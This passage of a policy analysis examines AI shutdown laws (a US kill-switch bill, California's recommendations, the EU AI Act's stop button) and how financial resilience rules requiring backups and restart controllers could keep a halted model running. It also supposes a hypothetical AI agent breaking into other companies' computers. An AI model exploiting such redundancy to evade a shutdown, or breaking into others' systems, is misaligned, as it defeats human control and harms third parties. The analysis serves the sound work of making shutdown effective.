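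The company might not owe a fine, because the draft doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A forgotten restart controller could well be such a defect.

An order also binds only the company that receives it. A cloud provider that sells a model as part of its own service could also be covered if it earns enough from the model, but it would presumably need its own order. A bank that downloads a model's published weights and runs them for its own use is not covered, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. A small hosting company with $50 million in revenue is not covered either.

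*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two later bills that approach the problem differently. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the US standards agency NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act nine days later. Colgan and colleagues consider current proposals insufficient to make a fast power cut possible, and write that they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act does require a technical capability, but their criticism mostly holds for a redundant workload.

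### California's order and recommendations

California has moved quickly but has not yet required an off switch either. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on September 18, directed a state agency to report by November 16 on possible changes to the state's AI laws, including a mandatory "kill switch" for frontier models that an independent organization would continually verify. The agency was to assess whether this was technically feasible and how effective it might be.

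The recommendations, published on November 18, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power when companies refused to contain a system themselves. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and they would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.

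All of this needs legislation, and legislators cannot propose new bills until they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Requiring developers to demonstrate a shutdown is better than requiring only that they be able to perform one. A developer could pass an easy version of the test by cutting off users' access, as Anthropic did with two models in June, while every replica stayed loaded. The state would learn much more from a test that left the restart controllers on and included a second check a week later.

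### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU has already passed a narrower stop requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that score people's creditworthiness and those that help run electricity or water supplies. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most uses, including those two, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

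The button applies to a single system in use. If a bank's credit-scoring tool sends its requests to the 900-replica model, pressing the button stops the tool, but the replicas continue to serve everyone else. Under Article 15 of the same act, developers may make high-risk systems robust through redundancy, including backups. The EU's lawmakers evidently saw no contradiction between a backup and a stop button, and for one tool in one bank there needn't be one, as long as the button also stops the backup.

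### Whether a firm can obey both

Resilience rules protect a function, such as payments, and don't require a firm to perform it with a particular model. A shutdown order requires a particular model to be turned off but doesn't dictate how payments are made. A firm that can do the same work another way can therefore lose the model and still meet its legal duties.

Suppose an EU clearing house uses the 900-replica model to correct trade records that don't match, and the government orders the model's developer to halt it at 14:00. The clearing house keeps an older program for the same job. Its staff need 20 minutes to learn of the halt, 30 minutes to decide and an hour to start the old program:

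time to substitute = 20 + 30 + 60 = 110 minutes

The function is back at 15:50, ten minutes inside the two-hour limit. But the older program is slower. If 30,000 records arrive every hour until 18:00 and 5,000 an hour after that, its capacity determines whether the clearing house can finish the day's work:

| Capacity of the old program | Backlog at 18:00 | Backlog cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 records an hour | 76,667 | 23:07 |
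| 15,000 records an hour | 87,500 | 02:45 the next day |

With the slower program, the clearing house would meet the two-hour limit but still miss the end-of-day deadline. An annual test that only checked whether the old program started would not reveal this.

The resilience rules also leave some room to wait before activating a backup. The European Union requires that activation not endanger the security of a firm's systems or data. Under the international committees' 2016 guidance on cyberattacks, clearing houses should use judgment about resuming so that they don't make the danger worse. If the only backup were another copy of an agent that had been breaking into computers, a clearing house could cite both texts as reasons to leave the backup off, though neither would excuse it for having no other way to do the work.

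Losing access to a model is now a realistic risk for firms. After the US government's order in June 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 19 days. A UK bank would struggle to argue that a repeat is not a "severe but plausible" scenario. McEachran's article advises organizations to plan for a shutdown.

The June withdrawal also shows how simple switching to a substitute can be. A customer that had already tested its software on Opus 4.8, the older model Anthropic recommended instead of Fable 5, might only have needed to change a setting. An earlier version is a poor substitute, though, if officials suspect it shares the fault.

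### Where the conflict remains

Some functions may have no substitute. A firm that replaced 200 analysts with an AI model three years ago can't rehire them in two hours, and it may have switched off the software they used. If the developer were ordered to shut the model down, the firm would still have to comply with the resilience rules. The two laws bind different companies, so neither company has to break one law to obey the other, but the developer's compliance would put the firm in breach of its own duties.

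A second difficulty arises when many regulated firms use the same model. Suppose 40 banks generate all 600 units of the model's peak demand, and each has a contract that lets it switch to the same backup model from another developer. Each bank tests the switch separately and succeeds. But if the backup developer has room for only 150 more units, halting the first model would send it four times the demand it can accept. AWS customers in the Gulf had a similar problem in March 2026, when many of them needed replacement machines at once.

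DORA asks each firm to consider how much it depends on a single supplier, but a bank cannot see what other banks have arranged. Regulators could, since they collect firms' registers of technology contracts and use them to decide which providers are critical. They would need to know which model each service uses as well as which company provides it.

Exit plans conflict most directly with an off switch, because a plan to move the same model to another provider can satisfy DORA. A bank that uses Claude through AWS might plan to switch to Claude on Google Cloud. This would help during an AWS outage, but not if the developer halted Claude everywhere. If the halt reached AWS first, the bank's software would send its requests to Google Cloud, and the extra load could cause Google to start more replicas.

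The problem is worse if the bank runs published weights on its own account. Under its recovery plan, staff or software must then start the model somewhere else within a set time, and regulators expect the plan to work. In effect, the bank is a restart controller that the developer doesn't know about. The AI Kill Switch Act would not let officials order this bank to stop, although a bank regulator might have that power.

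### Which duty should come first

Supporters of strict resilience rules can point out that AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all had large outages in 2025, whereas governments have rarely ordered an AI model withdrawn. A mistaken or forged shutdown order would cause the same harm as an outage, and a mechanism that can stop a model everywhere within a minute is an attractive target for attackers. Redundancy may also make a necessary halt more likely, because officials will hesitate less if hospitals and payment systems have a backup.

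The argument for giving priority to the halt is that an outage mainly harms a service's own users, while an agent that breaks into other companies harms people who never agreed to rely on it. Engineers can usually end an outage within a day, but the damage from the agent may grow for as long as it runs. The agent's developer loses money by stopping it and so may delay. The resilience rules were also written for accidents, in which the backup is as harmless as the original.

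Both arguments are sound. Outages are frequent enough to justify protecting payments and hospitals, but their frequency is a poor reason to protect one particular model when the work can be done another way. In an emergency, halting the model should therefore take priority, and the resilience rules should ensure that the work continues without it. Where no substitute exists, officials have to choose between the harm of losing the service and the harm of leaving the model running. They might leave a restricted version running for a hospital, for instance with no access to tools or the internet. This would not be a halt, but the bill's graduated approach would allow it.

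### What a consistent rule would need

A rule that served both purposes would have to define a substitute more strictly than DORA defines an exit plan. If a function relies on an AI model, the substitute should work without that model, wherever the model runs. Regulators should also arrange some tests in which many firms switch at once, and measure both the backlog and the time to restart.

Regulated firms and developers would also have to declare which model a service uses, where its requests go if the model stops, who holds copies of the weights, and what software or staff could start another copy. DORA's registers already record the contracts and could be extended to cover the rest. The declarations would help an attacker, so they should be confidential. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that companies submit is already exempt from freedom of information laws.

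Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorize a shutdown in one sentence, but that it is harder to know what evidence should trigger the shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure. A developer could test the procedure without stopping a live service by running a small copy of the workload, perhaps one replica in each of the nine zones, with its usual restart controllers and backups. An independent organization would order a halt without warning, time it, and keep checking for eight days to catch weekly tasks. Some customers could switch to their substitutes on the same day.

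The order should also be reworded to name the workload instead of a list of sites, require the company to disable restarts before it confirms the halt, and specify who may lift the order. The bill already requires the company to notify users about an order and how it might affect them. The company could use the same notice to tell them not to start the model elsewhere, though regulators would need the power to enforce that against a bank that holds its own copy.
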